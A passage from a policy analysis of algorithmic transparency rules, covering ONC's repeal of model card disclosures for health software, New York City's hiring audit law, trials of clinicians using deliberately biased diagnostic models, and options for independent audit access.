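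The others concerned fairness between companies and the pace of innovation. Makers of certified software had to publish these facts while other companies selling similar tools did not, and developers said the work held back new products. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

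The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make medical record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

### What hospitals and researchers replied

The government presented the repeal as relief for health care providers as well as developers, but the American Hospital Association (2026), the main body representing hospitals, opposed this part of it and asked ONC to keep the duty. The association speaks for nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. Its members had described the cards as one of the few standard sources of information about AI that help them buy and introduce tools.

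The American Medical Informatics Association (2026), whose members include clinicians and researchers who work with health data, thought ONC was considering the wrong readers. The hospital committee that decides whether to adopt a model is a more natural reader than a ward nurse, and it can pass on what it learns as guidance to staff. The association said health systems already request model cards from suppliers when considering a product. It also asked what search or monitoring supported the claim that no evidence existed.

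California's attorney general answered each of the four reasons. His office had been asking hospitals about bias in their software since 2022. Many replied that they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals generally could not see how suppliers had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. He argued that if readers find the cards too hard to understand, ONC should improve the cards.

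He also pointed out that federal law still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, even though the repeal removes a standard source of that information. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* quotes a similar complaint from MGMA, the association of medical practices, which warned that practices could face a greater burden of evaluation and liability.

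### How much the dispute shows

ONC is right that nobody has shown that the cards protected a patient. The objectors mostly offer evidence that people want transparency. In one survey that California cites, about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency about AI important, but they were members of a coalition that promotes it. The informatics association cites a poll in which 78% of doctors said information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful. People often say they want information that they later don't read. The Californian inquiry is better evidence, but it shows that hospitals lacked information before the rule, not that the cards supplied it.

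But ONC's evidence didn't justify its conclusion that the benefits were not being realised. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so the proposal came after less than a year of use. Hospitals rarely buy record software, and the predicted savings were spread over a decade. If a hospital committee read a card and turned down a tool, the public normally wouldn't find out. Finding no effect under these conditions is weak evidence that there was none, as it would be in an audit of too few patients.

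ONC could have run a better test by asking developers to count how often staff opened the cards, surveying purchasing committees about tools they had refused or restricted, and comparing hospitals that used the cards with similar hospitals that did not. The evidence that the requirement held back innovation was no stronger, since it came from the companies that had to comply.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the disclosures but making them machine-readable and treating them as one part of continuous monitoring. A hospital could then compare the performance a developer promised with the results in its own records. This could help catch models that pass tests before release but change afterwards, though nobody has tried it at scale.

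Hospitals can still require the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group with its own AI committee may manage that, but a small one has less bargaining power and often fewer people who can interpret the answers. The informatics association also fears that developers will start charging for features that certification used to guarantee. ONC expects lighter requirements to bring more competitors into the market, and in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) it promises providers more choice. More choice is useful to buyers who can tell the products apart, and in June 2026 health organisations were asking the government for help with this (Olsen, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, 2026).

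### New York City's hiring law

New York City has applied a stricter duty to hiring and promotion since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Employers who use software to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and tell candidates that they use such software. For each sex, race and combination of the two, the audit divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix a low one, so it relies on publication to change their behavior.

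Few employers then published the documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for them as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice for applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations. The published audits may also be unrepresentative, since an employer with poor results has a reason to conclude that its software falls outside the law.

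In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a report on how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, and it had received two in the first two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

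A system based on complaints was unlikely to work here, because a rejected applicant usually can't know that software was involved, and the notice that would tell her is one of the documents employers didn't post. The New York results are strong evidence that a duty to publish fails if companies can exempt themselves and nobody checks. They provide almost no evidence on whether a published audit reduces bias, because so few employers published one.

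### Showing clinicians the reasons

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) reports a better test of the claim that explanations protect users. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases about patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

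For some cases, the clinicians saw a prediction from either an ordinary model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour a diagnosis of pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see an explanation, which was a heat map over the chest X-ray. For the biased models, the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

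| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Adding explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

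Training might help, since two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, but a small trial in Pakistan gives some reason for doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received correct advice. The average diagnostic score was 73% in the first group and 85% in the second. The trial shows that trained doctors can still follow bad advice, though the errors were unrelated to race or sex and the trial did not test an explanation.

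Both experiments used written cases, and doctors may be more careful or more hurried with real patients. Heat maps also explain a model's output poorly, and the fault about asthma was much easier to see in the readable pneumonia model. But the researchers who found that fault had time to study every graph and the authority to keep the model away from patients, while a clinician looking at one heat map for one patient is much less able to find a fault or act on it.

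### Who can act on the information

In the cases where disclosure worked, the information reached people with the skill to understand it, access to enough detail, and the power to change the outcome.

| Case | Skill | Access | Power to act | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies named in *Gender Shades* | Yes | Yes | Yes, over their own products | Errors fell sharply | Moderate for better products, none for fewer injuries |
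| Kidney formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the kidney organisations and transplant network took it up | Race term removed, waiting times corrected | Strong, but a single case |
| US model card rule | In some hospitals | Yes, since 2025 | Partly, if another product exists | Unknown | Very weak in both directions |
| New York City hiring law | Rarely among applicants | Rarely | The city could enforce, but applicants could do little | Few audits published | Strong on non-publication, none on bias |
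| Heat maps for clinicians | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, for the patient in front of them | No clear protection | Fairly strong for heat maps, little for other explanations |

Five cases are too few to prove that these conditions made the difference, and meeting them doesn't guarantee success. British officials met them all, but police forces still resisted a fix for their face search software because the fix gave them fewer suspects. The companies in *Gender Shades* had the opposite incentive because a competitor's better figures appeared in the same table. Publication may matter most when it changes what the people in charge stand to lose.

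Evidence on redress is particularly limited. The kidney patients got redress from the transplant network, which could rewrite its own waiting list. They did not have to prove in court that the formula had harmed them. A job applicant rejected by a secret hiring model has no similar institution to turn to.

What a disclosure should contain also depends on who will read it. A purchasing committee needs the full results by group, while a clinician needs only a short warning. ONC's rule required the same 31 facts to be shown to everyone who used the software, and ONC then judged the rule mainly by whether clinicians had opened the disclosure.

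### Independent access

An organisation under audit can influence what its auditors see. The main response is to give auditors access that does not depend on the organisation's goodwill.

Testers can keep the test cases private so that developers can't prepare for them. Developers who want NIST to evaluate their face recognition software submit it to the institute, which runs it on photos the developers don't have. NIST doesn't need to know how the software works. The same approach could work for medical models if a public body or a group of hospitals kept a set of patient records for testing and never released it. They would need to replace the records regularly as patients and equipment changed, and include enough patients from small groups who have the condition being tested for.

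Customers can also give researchers access, as a hospital did for Obermeyer and colleagues. A hospital that wants such a check needs the right to keep the scores and share them with researchers, and it can obtain that right more easily before signing the contract.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss faults that its internals, training data or documentation would reveal. Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets. The researchers suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises. Bias auditors often benefit most from information that is less sensitive than the model's internals, such as how the developer chose the label, who is missing from the data, and which tests it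 ran but did not publish.

Access alone doesn't make an auditor independent. New York City bars auditors who helped develop or use the software or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors and collect the fees from the companies, which would remove much of the incentive to please the employer. But the regulator would need staff and money for this, and the city department had trouble handling two complaints.

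US lending comes closer to this arrangement because government examiners inspect the lenders. How strict they are depends on the administration, and they have become less strict since 2025.

A Medicare pilot is a recent example of a government checking AI that it pays for. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve treatments in advance, and their pay depends partly on savings from refusals. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%.

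The agency had the access and the power to demand changes, but it did not tell the public. The records came out in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. The reported figures combine all patients, so they can't show whether the wrong refusals affected some groups more than others.
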